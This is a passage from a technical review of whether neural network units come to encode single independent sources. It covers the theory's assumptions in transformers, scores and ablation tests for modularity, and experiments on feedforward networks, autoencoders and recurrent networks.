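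Their measurements also support the role of Adam. In Pythia, the raw gradient would increase the weights behind the large coordinates at a relative rate of about 0.0001, while weight decay shrinks them at 0.01. The gradient is strong enough to maintain them only after Adam rescales it. Weight decay limits their size, and the peak scales roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$. The next normalization removes the vector's overall scale, so this limit, unlike an activity cost, gives the network little reason to prefer one code over another.

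The large coordinates may also have a purpose. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave transformers a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outliers reappeared inside it, which the paper takes as evidence that they serve a function. This is compatible with the role of Adam, because a transformer may need a large constant somewhere and Adam may be why it ends up on a single axis. The constant could also supply the offset that hidden units without biases need, but the experiments above do not test this.

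### Why special axes are not enough

Single-source units require a privileged basis whose axes each align with a source. Adam's bias toward certain coordinates does not depend on whether the sources are independent or on which combinations of their values occur.

The kurtosis test cannot distinguish the two because it compares the coordinates of one vector with each other and does not measure what makes any coordinate change. If one of 1,280 coordinates is always 30 and the others look like samples from a standard Gaussian, the kurtosis is about 220. Any rotation of the other 1,279 coordinates leaves the expected kurtosis the same, even one that turns single-source units into mixed ones.

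Even applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately does not guarantee specialized units. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for parts of recurrent networks that they could remove to impair one task while sparing another. In networks with tanh units, their selectivity score was 0 for groups of individual units and 0.37 for rotated subspaces, so the tasks separated along directions other than the units' axes. The residual stream can have this *subspace modularity* even if its axes have no special meaning.

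### A transformer trained with some of the theory's constraints

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, trained a transformer with several of the theory's ingredients. The model moved around a grid of locations and had to predict what it would observe next. Instead of using fixed position encodings, it updated an encoding $e_t$ after each movement:

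$$e_{t+1} = \sigma(e_tW_a),$$

where the matrix $W_a$ depends on the movement and $\sigma$ is either linear or a ReLU. The loss penalized the squared size of the weights and of the position encodings. With ReLU, the encodings were therefore nonnegative and had both an activity cost and a weight cost. The model applied LayerNorm with fixed gains only to the copy of the encoding that went into attention, so the recurrent encoding itself could still save energy.

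Some units in the encodings resembled grid cells, and others resembled band cells, which fire in stripes across space. The attention weights, which are nonnegative and add up to one, resembled place cells, each active around one location.

Whittington, Warren and Behrens computed queries and keys from position alone and values from observations alone. This design already separated position from observations, so their results do not test whether a transformer separates independent sources by itself. Grid-like units also appeared with a linear $\sigma$, so they did not require nonnegativity.

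The main experiments in Whittington and colleagues' 2022 paper on the theory used feedforward networks, autoencoders and a model of spatial navigation, but no standard transformer. A closer test would train a standard transformer with ReLU units, biases and a penalty on the squared activity of its MLP hidden layers, then check whether those units separate known independent sources.

### Which parts of a transformer meet the assumptions

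The table covers a standard pre-norm transformer trained with weight decay but no activity penalty. For the first three assumptions, it records whether the design or the training enforces the condition. For the two affine conditions, "partly met" means that the condition can hold, at least approximately, but nothing guarantees it. The last column covers only the form of the readout, since predicting the next token does not require any layer to recover the sources exactly. The table omits the requirement for more units than sources because nobody knows how many sources a language model's data have.

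| Location | Nonnegative units | Activity cost | Bounded readout | Affine code | Affine readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Normalized vector | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| Averages in attention heads | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| MLP hidden layer, ReLU | Met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
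| MLP hidden layer, squared ReLU | Met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Met |
| MLP hidden layer, GELU | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| MLP hidden layer, SwiGLU or GeGLU | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |

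## How to tell whether a unit carries a single source

Telling whether a unit carries a single source requires measuring it, because a network can develop single-source units even if it violates the theory's assumptions, and can mix sources even if it meets most of them. The test starts with a list of sources and ends with an *ablation*, which removes units to see which function fails.

### List the sources and check their joint range

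The list should include every variable that changes across the inputs, even those that do not interest the experimenter. Such a list can be made for synthetic tasks and rendered images, but nobody has one for natural text.

The theory predicts single-source units only if the sources meet the range condition, which Dorrell and colleagues give in a form that one can draw. Their matrix $F$ has each centred source's squared minimum on the diagonal and the negatives of the covariances elsewhere. The optimal code is modular if and only if the convex hull of the centred data encloses the set of points $y$ with $y^\top F^{-1}y = 1$, which is usually an ellipse.

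How often the extreme combinations occur also matters, because real networks tolerate some error. In one example, the data are the four corners of a square, and one corner has a probability of only 0.01. The code was modular when reconstruction errors were penalized heavily and mixed when they were penalized less, because the network then fit only the other three corners.

No source on the list should determine another. Saha and colleagues tried to separate the exact content of digit images from the digit's category in a vision model's activity. An image's exact content determines its category, so activity that preserves the content cannot exclude the category, and their method found no separation.

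### Record activity over all combinations

With a feedforward network, an experimenter can present every combination of source values equally often, which makes the sources independent in the test even if they were correlated in training. But the theory only covers activity on the training data, and a ReLU unit that depends on one source there may behave differently on combinations that were absent from training. Experimenters usually have less control over the source combinations in recurrent networks and natural data, so the score has to account for correlated sources.

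The inputs should mix the sources, so that a network cannot get single-source units by copying its inputs.

### Score each unit

Both of the main scores use *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let $I_{ji}$ be the mutual information between unit $j$ and source $i$. The *mutual information ratio* of Whittington and colleagues first finds the share that belongs to each unit's favourite source,

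$$r_j = \frac{\max_i I_{ji}}{\sum_i I_{ji}}.$$

It then averages $r_j$ over the active units and rescales the average $\bar r$ for the number of sources, $k$:

$$\mathrm{MIR} = \frac{\bar r - 1/k}{1-1/k}.$$

The score is 1 if every active unit is informative about one source only, and 0 if every unit divides its information evenly.

Dorrell and colleagues replace $I_{ji}$ with what the unit reveals about a source once all the others are known:

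$$I(z_j; s_i \mid s_{-i}) = I(z_j; s) - I(z_j; s_{-i}),$$

where $s_{-i}$ stands for every source except $s_i$. They divide this by the uncertainty that remains about $s_i$ when the others are known, which gives a number between 0 and 1, and then take the same ratio and average. They call the result conditional InfoM.

Suppose two sources, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are each $+1$ or $-1$. One unit copies $s_1$, and another carries the sum $s_1+s_2$. The table shows a separate score for each unit, first with independent sources and then with sources that agree 90 percent of the time.

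| Unit | Sources | Bits about $s_1$ | Bits about $s_2$ | Mutual information ratio | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | independent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $s_1+s_2$ | independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $s_1$ | agree 90% | 1 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 1 |
| $s_1+s_2$ | agree 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the unit depends only on $s_1$, but $s_1$ also predicts $s_2$ well. The unit's ratio is therefore $1/1.53 = 0.65$, which rescales to 0.31. Once $s_1$ is known, the unit gives no further information about $s_2$, so the conditional score is 1. These sources are range-independent, so the theory predicts single-source units for them. Under the unconditional score, such units would wrongly count as evidence against the theory.

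Conditioning also detects mixing that the simpler score misses. A unit that carries the product of two independent sources has no mutual information with either one alone, so the simpler score's ratio is undefined. But once one source is known, the product determines the other, so the conditional score is 0.

The mutual information ratio has other weaknesses, some of which Whittington and colleagues acknowledge. It can work poorly for unusual response shapes such as spirals, and small amounts of information about other sources together lower the score. With six sources, a unit that carries 1 bit about its main source and 0.05 bits about each of the others scores only 0.76.

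The conditional score can be too strict. If the sources are discrete and the activity has no noise, even a tiny weight on a second source reveals that source completely once the first is known. An exact calculation then counts the unit as fully mixed, although in practice the result depends on noise and the estimator. Dorrell and colleagues also use a linear version, which counts only the information a linear predictor can extract. They prefer it when the network is trained to output the sources through a linear readout, because the network can't use any other information.

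Silent units can badly distort either average. Suppose 12 of 188 hidden units are active and perfectly selective, and the rest are silent. If estimation noise makes the silent units look evenly divided between sources, including them lowers the score from 1 to 0.06. Whittington and colleagues therefore exclude inactive units. Papers should report the activity cutoff with the score, because a high cutoff can also exclude weakly active units that mix sources.

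### Why scores that demand one unit per source mislead

The *mutual information gap*, a popular measure of disentanglement, takes the two units with the most information about each source and measures how much more the first has than the second. The score is high when exactly one unit represents each source, but it doesn't show whether that unit also represents other sources.

The theory does not predict that only one unit will carry each source. Several identical units can share a source without added penalty, and a source such as location in a plane needs at least two dimensions. Two copies of a perfectly selective unit are equally informative about their source, so the gap between them is zero. The same is true of an ON-OFF pair for a symmetric source.

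The gap can also be high for a mixed code. If one unit carries $s_1+2s_2$ for the binary sources above and every other unit is inactive, that unit's value determines both sources and the other units carry no information about them. The gap is then as large as possible for both sources.

### Compare with a rotated copy

A unit can look selective even when it is no more selective than a random combination of units. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) examined a network trained on handwritten digits and collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit. These images shared visible features, such as a diagonal stroke. The images that most strongly activated a random direction, which is a randomly weighted combination of many units, shared features just as clearly.

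*Network Dissection* (2017) addressed this concern with a control experiment. It applied a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ to the joint activity of the 256 units in a convolutional layer of an image classifier, and counted how many distinct visual concepts matched a unit before and after the rotation. It also rotated the activity gradually, using $Q^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A rotation preserves every distance between activity patterns, so any change in the count comes from the choice of axes.

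The same control works for the scores above, and the mutual information ratio is hard to interpret without it. In an exact calculation with two independent uniform sources, a unit that gives one source twice the weight of the other scores 0.58, and a unit with randomly oriented weights scores about 0.62 on average. A trained network that scores 0.6 on such a task may therefore be no more modular than a random rotation of itself. The comparison should use many rotations and rotate only the active units, because including silent units would spread the sources over more axes.

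Researchers also use rotations to test whether different networks learn the same axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) does this for networks trained from different initial weights. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) distinguishes axes that match those of another system from axes that match an interpretable feature. Only a match with a source is evidence for single-source units, because two networks could learn the same mixed units.

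### When a source is missing from the list

Dorrell and colleagues show how an incomplete list of sources can make a single-source unit look mixed. They trained a linear recurrent network with nonnegative activity and penalties on activity and weights. An agent moved around a 3-by-3 grid, and the network had to track the agent's displacement from three objects. The objects had random positions 80 percent of the time. The other 20 percent of the time, they stood in a line, each one step north-east of the next, so their positions were correlated but range-independent.

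When the analysis included all three objects, each unit was informative about only one. When the third object was left out, the units that tracked it appeared to be mixed. The objects' positions were correlated, so these units carried some information about the first two objects, and the analysis could not condition on the third.

The ratio makes this error worse because it ignores the amount of information. A unit with a conditional value of 0.05 for each of two sources gets the same score as a unit with a value of 1 for each. Looking at the values before taking the ratio helps, because a very active unit with little information about any listed source probably responds to something else. A more direct check in a deterministic feedforward network is to hold every listed source fixed and vary everything else in the input. If a unit's activity changes, the list is incomplete.

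### Ablate units and see which function fails

A unit can carry information that the network does not use. Saha and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. Using linear regression, they found one axis of activity that predicted the motion signal ($R^2 = 0.77$) and another that predicted the colour signal (0.76). Removing any single axis changed accuracy by less than 0.5 percent, so the networks did not depend on any one axis.

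An ablation can set a unit to zero or to its average, and the two can give different results when the code is affine. If a unit carries $s+1$, with $s$ uniform on $[-1,1]$, setting it to zero makes the readout of $s$ equal $-1$ on every input, with a mean squared error of $4/3$. Setting it to its average of 1 gives an error of $1/3$. In a deeper network, the shift from zeroing the unit could also disrupt later layers that do not use $s$, which would make the unit look more mixed than it is.

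Saha and colleagues look for separate functions at three levels. At each level they learn a matrix $Q$ that transforms the activity $h$ into $Qh$, and divide the new coordinates into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. The levels differ in which matrices they allow:

- Permutations only reorder the units, so each function must have its own units.
- Orthogonal matrices rotate the axes, so each function can have its own set of perpendicular directions.
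- General invertible matrices can also stretch and shear the activity, so the directions need not be perpendicular. A limit on the condition number, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, rules out extreme distortions.

A small network in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) represents two variables along separate directions in its hidden activity, but not in separate units. Its weights rotate the variables by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes them. Rotating the activity back gives two coordinates that match the variables exactly. Replacing one coordinate with its value from another input then changes the output just as changing the matching variable would.

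In their recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues remove a block by setting it to zero at every time step, transforming the rest back with $Q^{-1}$ and letting the network continue. They summarize the damage with a *double dissociation index*:

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}},\Delta_B^{\text{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}},\Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\ 0\big).$$

$\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ is the loss of accuracy on the function that an ablation targets, and $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ is the loss on the other function. Suppose removing block A lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on A and 5 on B, while removing block B lowers it by 30 on B and 10 on A. The index is $0.30-0.10=0.20$. If removing block B instead lowered accuracy on A by 35 points, the index would be zero. Requiring selective damage in both directions guards against cases where one function is more fragile and fails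 after any damage.

Saha and colleagues used the motion and colour networks to test whether a flexible matrix could create a separation that was not there. General invertible matrices gave an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random matrices with the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for matrices trained on shuffled targets.

The theory of source independence predicts that the two functions separate in individual units, without a rotation. If they separate only after a rotation, the code has subspace modularity, which any rotation of a modular code would also have. A test of the theory itself should use two functions that each recover one source.

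### Isolate the theory's ingredients

Even a convincing single-source unit does not show that the theory explains it. For that, an experimenter can train four versions of a network on the same task and data, switching nonnegativity and the activity cost on and off separately. The theory predicts an effect only when both are present:

| | Activity cost | No activity cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Nonnegative units** | Single-source units | No better than a rotated copy |
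| **Unconstrained units** | No better than a rotated copy | No better than a rotated copy |

All four versions need a weight cost that excludes the hidden biases, and none should use dropout or activity-dependent noise. Otherwise, the versions meant to have no activity cost would still have a partial one.

Dorrell and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained versions of a network that reports what shape an image contains and where it is. They switched all the constraints on or off together, so the comparison cannot show which ones mattered. Whittington and colleagues removed one constraint at a time, which comes closer to the full design.

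Changing only nonnegativity is harder in a nonlinear network, because replacing ReLU with tanh also changes the shape of the response. One solution is to compare $\tanh(x)$ with $1+\tanh(x)$. Layers using either function can compute the same functions with the same weights, since the next layer's bias can cancel the added 1, but only $1+\tanh(x)$ is nonnegative. Each pair of runs should start from the same initial weights. Task error should also be similar in all four versions, because a strong activity cost might otherwise raise the score by making the network drop a source.

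If single-source units appear only when both ingredients are present, changing the data gives a further test. Removing a corner from the sources' joint range should produce more mixing than adding the same amount of dependence while keeping every corner. Dorrell and colleagues use this comparison to separate the effect of range from that of correlation.

A negative result in a ReLU network is harder to interpret, because mixed ON-OFF pairs can use as little energy as single-source pairs. The experimenter should therefore check how well an affine function of the sources fits each unit's activity. If the fit is poor, the corrected theorem does not apply.

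## Single-source units in trained feedforward networks and autoencoders

Single-source units appear fairly reliably in small feedforward networks when researchers impose the theory's constraints. There is less evidence from ordinary training, and the best-understood case produced mixed units. This matters for applying the theory because few networks outside these experiments are trained with a penalty on activity.

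The table lists the constraints imposed in each constrained experiment. Whittington and colleagues trained the first five kinds of network, and Dorrell and colleagues trained the last three. An autoencoder compresses its input into a small set of *latent units* and reconstructs the input from them, so in most of these autoencoders the activity penalty applies only to those units.

| Network | Nonnegativity | Activity cost | Weight cost | Readout |
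|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer ReLU networks | ReLU | all hidden layers | all layers | linear |
| Linear autoencoder | soft penalty | latent units | all layers | linear, then a sigmoid |
| Category autoencoder | soft penalty | latent units | all layers | linear, then a sigmoid |
| Deep autoencoder | soft penalty | latent units | all layers | nonlinear |
| Variational autoencoders | ReLU | part of the standard loss | part of the decoder | nonlinear |
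| What-where network | ReLU | hidden layer | all layers | linear |
| Source autoencoder | soft penalty | latent units | all layers | nonlinear |
| Image autoencoder | none | none | weight decay | nonlinear |

### Deep ReLU networks

Whittington and colleagues extended their one-layer ablation to ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 180 to 188 units. The task was again to turn six mixtures of the sources into six other mixtures. They penalized activity and weights in every layer, and every hidden layer became modular.

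They then cubed each of the six mixed inputs and left the targets unchanged. Now the early layers had mixed units, and only the later layers were modular.

First-layer units had to mix sources. Each cubed input is the cube of a weighted sum of all six sources, and a first-layer unit takes a weighted sum of these cubes. Such a sum depends on one source alone only if the matrix happens to copy that source straight into one input, which a random matrix practically never does. The early layers must at least approximately undo the cubing before a weighted sum can isolate a single source and the penalties can favour units that do so.

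Depth therefore helps by making the sources linearly available. In a deep network, mixed units in an early layer are weak evidence against the theory, because the input may make single-source units impossible there.

Does the theorem explain the modular layers? It covers them only if their units are affine in the sources, and an ON-OFF code would use less activity. But an ON-OFF code also needs larger weights, and these networks had a penalty on both. Suppose one hidden layer must recover a source with variance $\sigma^2$ and a range that extends $a$ to either side of its mean. Let $\beta_{\text{act}}$ and $\beta_{\text{weight}}$ be the strengths of the two penalties. With each code at its best scale, a single affine unit has a lower total penalty than an ON-OFF pair when

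$$\beta_{\text{act}}\,(a^2-\sigma^2) < 3\,\beta_{\text{weight}}.$$

The sources in this experiment were uniform between 0 and 1, so $a^2-\sigma^2 = 1/6$, and the affine unit has a lower total penalty as long as the activity penalty coefficient is less than 18 times the weight penalty coefficient. Whittington and colleagues used 0.001 for activity and 0.0001 for weights, a ratio of 10, which makes the affine unit's total penalty about 13 percent lower.

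This compares only two codes in one layer, so it does not prove that the affine code is optimal. It does suggest that the theorem may describe these ReLU networks better than the corrigendum's counterexample implies. That counterexample fixes the size of the readout and does not penalize the incoming weights. A direct test would be to fit an affine function of the sources to each unit's activity.

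### Autoencoders with linear and nonlinear decoders

The linear autoencoder of Whittington and colleagues is close to the theorem's setting, except for the sigmoid at its output. It received 50 numbers, each a random linear combination of six uniform sources, and had ten latent units, with no hidden layers before or after them. Random directions in 50 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.14, so the sources were nearly perpendicular in the data. The latent units became single-source, as the theorem predicts, but only when all the constraints were present. Removing any one constraint prevented this, which is evidence that the theorem's mechanism produced the result.

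The category autoencoder tested the related theorem about categories, which holds even when earlier layers are nonlinear. Its data were only six fixed vectors, one per category. The encoder had three hidden layers, and the decoder had none. With the constraints, each latent unit came to represent a single category. A penalty on the absolute values of the activity produced the same result, so this experiment cannot distinguish the theory's mechanism from ordinary sparsity.

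For the deep autoencoder, Whittington and colleagues generated the data by passing the six sources through a random ReLU network. The encoder and decoder each had three hidden layers. Again, only the constrained versions developed single-source latent units.

This last result is the most interesting for machine learning, but the theory explains less of it than it seems to. A linear decoder can undo rotations of the sources, but nonnegativity makes those rotations require more activity. If the decoder is nonlinear, it can also undo nonlinear transformations of the sources, some of which require no extra activity.

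For example, two independent sources, each uniform on $[-1,1]$, evenly fill the square with corners at $(\pm1,\pm1)$. Rotating each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, and falls to zero at distance 1, twists the inside of a disc and leaves the rest of the square unchanged. The twist preserves area, so the points still fill the square evenly and the two new coordinates are also independent and uniform. Units that carry these coordinates need the same offsets and have the same mean squared activity as units that carry the original sources, but each depends on both sources.

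So nonnegativity and the activity penalty cannot favour the original sources over the twisted ones. If the deep autoencoder avoids twisted codes, the reason is probably the weight penalty and the architecture, since producing and undoing a twist takes extra computation. Whittington and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, no method can recover independent sources from an arbitrary nonlinear mixture. Their experiment shows that the constraints help in practice, but the theorem's mechanism can explain only the absence of rotations, not the absence of twists.

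### Variational autoencoders

The encoder of a *variational autoencoder* (VAE) outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$ for each latent unit. The decoder receives a random sample from the corresponding Gaussian distribution. Besides the reconstruction error, the loss includes a term that keeps each distribution close to a standard normal one, called the *prior*. For one unit it is

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2 + v - 1 - \log v\right).$$

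Unlike most networks, a standard VAE already penalizes squared activity through the $\mu^2$ term. Whittington and colleagues only had to add nonnegativity, by applying a ReLU to the means, and a penalty on the weights of the decoder's fully connected layers. They call the ReLU an odd choice with a Gaussian prior, which also allows negative values, but it made comparison with earlier work easier.

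They trained these models, each with ten latent units, on two standard image datasets. Shapes3D contains simple coloured objects in a room and has six sources, while dSprites contains flat shapes and has five. They scored the models using the mutual information gap.

The gap rose with the strength of the weight penalty and was generally higher than in the baseline models, $\beta$-VAEs, which multiply the prior term by a factor $\beta$ to encourage separate latent variables. Adding a ReLU to the $\beta$-VAEs also raised their scores on Shapes3D.

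That last comparison is the most direct evidence about the mechanism, because the activity cost was present with and without the ReLU. A VAE can separate sources even without nonnegativity, because it adds noise to each latent unit independently, which already makes its latent axes differ from rotated ones. The improvement with the ReLU suggests that nonnegativity contributes something beyond this effect. However, the ReLU also changes the shape of a unit's response, so the comparison does not completely isolate nonnegativity.

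As the previous section explained, a high gap does not rule out mixed units. Whittington and colleagues checked more directly by varying one latent unit at a time and looking at the decoded images, which mostly changed in one respect. High gaps also suggest that most sources had one main unit rather than an ON-OFF pair.

A model can score well but lose information. On dSprites, the high-scoring $\beta$-VAEs reconstructed images poorly because they had dropped latent dimensions, and the high-scoring constrained model that the paper examines had also dropped a dimension. On both collections, though, the constrained models had high gaps and reconstructed images accurately.

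### Removing combinations of source values

Dorrell and colleagues keep the network fixed and change the data, using the comparison described earlier between missing corners and added correlations. They also remove central combinations of source values, which should matter much less than removing extreme ones.

To compare these changes fairly, they measure how strongly the sources depend on one another with

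$$\frac{\sum_i H(s_i) - H(s)}{\sum_i H(s_i) - \max_i H(s_i)},$$

where $H(s_i)$ is the entropy of one source and $H(s)$ the entropy of all of them together. The measure is 0 for independent sources and 1 when a single source determines all the others.

In the what-where task, the input is a 9-by-9 image with one pixel on, divided into nine 3-by-3 regions. The network outputs two numbers from 1 to 9, one for the region that contains the pixel and one for the pixel's position within that region. The network has 25 ReLU units and a linear readout, and is trained with equal penalties on squared activity and squared weights.

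Each pixel has its own set of incoming weights, so a unit can have any response to each of the 81 images, and the input does not force the units to separate the two sources. When all 81 images were present, the units still separated them, with one group following the region and another following the position within it. The same happened with letter-like shapes made of five pixels.

When Dorrell and colleagues turned off all the constraints at once, units responded to both sources. They show the units' responses for this control but do not give a modularity score.

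Removing one image from a corner of the 9-by-9 table of combinations left the units modular, but removing more than one from the same corner produced mixed units. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not produce mixed units, even when the gaps reached all four corners. Repeating some images to correlate the two sources caused less mixing than corner removal did at the same level of dependence.

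The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but its size does not seem to match. The network appears to mix sources with far fewer combinations missing than the linear condition from the range theorem allows. With the sources numbered 1 to 9, that condition still favours single-source units after a whole 3-by-3 block of combinations is removed at one corner. One possible reason for the difference is that the network's units can bend their responses around a gap in the data, which affine units cannot do. Another is that the network tolerates small errors, whereas the theorem requires exact recovery.

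The source autoencoder had to reproduce three sources, each with 21 values between 0 and 1, through six latent units. Its encoder and decoder were small ReLU networks. The latent units were modular when the sources were independent. Removing corner combinations of source values caused far more mixing than removing central ones or adding correlations.

The modular result alone is weak evidence, because each input was already a single source and the network could have copied its inputs. The comparison between datasets is more convincing, because the inputs were equally separate in every dataset, but the latent units still mixed sources when corners were missing.

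However, the code may not have been affine. The activity penalty was 100 times the weight penalty. In the one-layer comparison above, ON-OFF pairs incur a lower total penalty once this ratio exceeds 18, though that threshold applies only roughly to a deeper network. The six latent units were also exactly enough for one pair per source. If the network did use ON-OFF pairs, the activity penalty would not explain why they lined up with the sources.

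The third experiment used Isaac3D, a collection of realistic rendered images. Dorrell and colleagues varied six of its nine sources, which gave 12,288 images. Their autoencoder had twelve latent units, each restricted to ten values, and strong weight decay. It did not require units to be nonnegative or penalize their activity. They regard limiting each unit to a few values as a machine-learning counterpart of those two constraints, since it also singles out the axes and limits how much information each unit can carry.

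Corner removal again caused more mixing than the other changes. This supports the conclusion that the range of the sources matters, but the mechanism must be different because offsets play no part. The explanation may be capacity, with no role for energy. If two sources have ten levels each, their sum has 19, too many for one unit with ten values. Removing the centre leaves all 19 levels, but removing a corner eliminates some, which could make mixing easier.

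### Winner-take-all layers

Single-source units can also arise without an energy penalty. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) studies networks whose last hidden layer consists of several groups of units. In each group, the unit with the largest input outputs 1 and the others output 0. A linear readout with sigmoid outputs then solves many classification tasks at once.

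Each source is a categorical variable, such as shape or colour, and any transformation that preserves all the information may scramble the sources. The theorem assumes that the layer has one group per source and one unit per category, that every combination of categories occurs, and that the tasks are varied enough to determine every category. Under these assumptions, if the network solves all the tasks perfectly, each group must represent exactly one source and each unit exactly one category.

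This is because the readout is linear. Suppose there are two sources with two categories each, and one group of units represents the first source while another represents whether the two sources match. Together the groups contain all the information, but recovering the second source from them is the XOR problem, which no weighted sum can solve. The network would therefore fail at tasks that depend on that source. The only codes that allow a linear readout of every source are relabellings of the original sources and their categories.

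Energy cannot contribute to this result because one unit per group is active on every input, so the squared activity always equals the number of groups, whatever the units represent. The activities are nonnegative, but this alone would not give one code lower energy than another. The theorem therefore supports the conclusion that single-source units can be optimal, but it relies on a mechanism other than minimizing energy.

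Training does not always reach the solution. With five sources of five categories each and 30 tasks, three of five runs solved the tasks perfectly, all with the predicted code. With four sources in a version of dSprites, three of five runs succeeded, and the other two recovered 26 and 28 of the 29 categories. The image experiment also penalized the absolute values of the readout weights; preliminary runs without this penalty gave weaker results. Replacing the hard competition with a softmax, its smooth counterpart, failed because the outputs blurred and no unit clearly won.

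The claim is weaker when the groups have more units than there are categories. Gutheil and colleagues call a code symbolic if the active units show which category is present. A unit that is active only for red squares depends on both colour and shape, but it would still qualify if other units covered the remaining red shapes. In one run, a group of ten units represented a source with only three categories, and its spare units carried information about a second source. Those units were mixed, and Gutheil and colleagues note that larger groups make such codes easier to find.

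### Ordinary training and learning speed

In *Make Haste Slowly*, which also reports the XOR experiment described earlier, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence from training without these constraints. They trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units by gradient descent, without encouraging units to specialize by context. In their main task, the network receives two one-hot inputs, an item's identity and a context, and must output the item's properties. Some properties apply in all three contexts, and others in only one.

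No unit became specific to one context. Some units were active on every input. The rest fell into three groups, each active in two of the three contexts. With four or five contexts, each group was active in all but one, so sharing increased with the number of contexts.

To explain this, Jarvis and colleagues describe the ReLU network as a set of linear pathways that switch on for some inputs and off for others. They can do this because a ReLU unit is linear whenever it is active. When they gave such a model the right switching pattern, its loss followed that of the ReLU network throughout training. A model with one pathway per context learned more slowly, and its loss did not match the ReLU network's.

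When training starts from small weights, a linear pathway learns a pattern faster when its inputs and targets correlate more strongly, summed over the inputs for which it is active. This sum is larger for a pathway active in two contexts than for one active in a single context, so shared pathways reduce the error first and leave little for specialized ones to learn. Jarvis and colleagues prove that at most two switching patterns could reproduce the network's loss, and they use simulations to conclude that only theirs does.

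This result is not a counterexample to the source-independence theory, because the training had no activity cost and the task itself requires mixed units. A property that an item has in only one context depends on both the item and the context, and a linear readout cannot compute it from units that each respond to only one of them. Even a unit specific to one context would be mixed if it also carried information about the item. The result does contradict the idea that ordinary ReLU training separates functions into different units by default.

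Similarly, in the XOR experiment, a simpler solution with two kinds of unit would work for any positive $\Delta$, but the network learns four kinds until $\Delta$ reaches $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$. Below that value, the four-way solution is faster to learn.

Units were still shared across contexts when Jarvis and colleagues added a second hidden layer. Every unit in the first layer was active on every input, so that layer acted as a linear map common to all contexts. The second layer could have used more elaborate switching patterns, but its context-dependent groups were again active in two of the three contexts. In the constrained networks of Whittington and colleagues, however, units separated as the layers approached the output. The two studies differ in their tasks as well as their penalties. The targets of Whittington and colleagues are linear in the sources, so the last layer does not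 require mixed units, whereas the context task requires them right up to the readout.

### The size of the initial weights

The size of the initial weights may also affect whether units specialize. If the initial weights are large, a wide network can fit its targets by changing each weight very little, which is called the *lazy* regime. Its hidden units then largely keep their random initial tuning, which mixes sources. If the initial weights are small, the network has to learn its hidden features during training.

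Jarvis and colleagues show that small initial weights are not enough to produce single-source units. Their XOR networks started from weights with a standard deviation of about 0.00002 and still developed mixed units. The features were highly structured, but the structure reflected which pathways learned fastest.

Dorrell and colleagues also started from fairly small weights in the what-where network, and in the source autoencoder they scaled a standard initialization down to 30 percent. Their modular networks therefore had both the penalties and a favourable starting point. A weight penalty should make that starting point matter less, because it gradually removes initial weights that the task does not need. Training the same constrained network from several initial scales would show whether the penalty removes the starting point's effect entirely.

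Learning may also influence how many units encode the same source, which the theory's costs do not determine. Whittington and colleagues suggest that training may favour fewer units per source because fewer weights then have to align. The code would be modular with either few or many units per source, but this preference could explain why a network with 188 hidden units might use only a few of them for six sources.

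## Single-source units in trained recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its hidden activity back into itself at every time step, so the same units have to store information and compute. When researchers train one such network on many tasks, its units often specialize by task if their activity cannot go negative. This is only weak support for the theory, because a unit that is active in only one task usually still responds to several variables within that task, which makes it a mixed unit. Better evidence comes from small networks trained on known sources, and all of these networks were trained with penalties on activity and weights.

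### Networks trained on many tasks

Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, trained each of their recurrent networks on a set of tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. The units formed clusters that served different tasks when the activation function was rectifying, but not when it was tanh. For the tanh networks, Yang and colleagues suggested that it may be better to study the units' joint activity than single units.

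*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) found that networks reuse parts of their computation across tasks. A *dynamical motif* is a pattern of activity over time that carries out one step, such as holding a direction in memory. The motifs matched clusters of units when activity could not be negative. Driscoll and colleagues proposed that tanh networks also have this structure, but that it does not line up with the units.

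Saha and colleagues later tested that proposal with 11 of these tasks. Their networks had 256 units and followed the rule

$$h_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)h_t + \alpha\,\phi(W_{\text{rec}}h_t + W_{\text{in}}u_t + b) + \xi_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the input, $\phi$ is softplus or tanh, $\alpha = 0.2$, and $\xi_t$ is noise of constant variance. With softplus, the state is a running average of positive numbers, so apart from the noise it stays nonnegative. The input contained two rings of direction signals, a signal to wait, and a one-hot cue for the current task. Their description of the training lists no penalty on activity or weights. Networks of both kinds exceeded 95 percent accuracy on every task.

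To find specialized units, they used a score from Yang and colleagues called *fractional task variance*. For a pair of tasks A and B it is

$$\mathrm{FTV} = \frac{V_A - V_B}{V_A + V_B},$$

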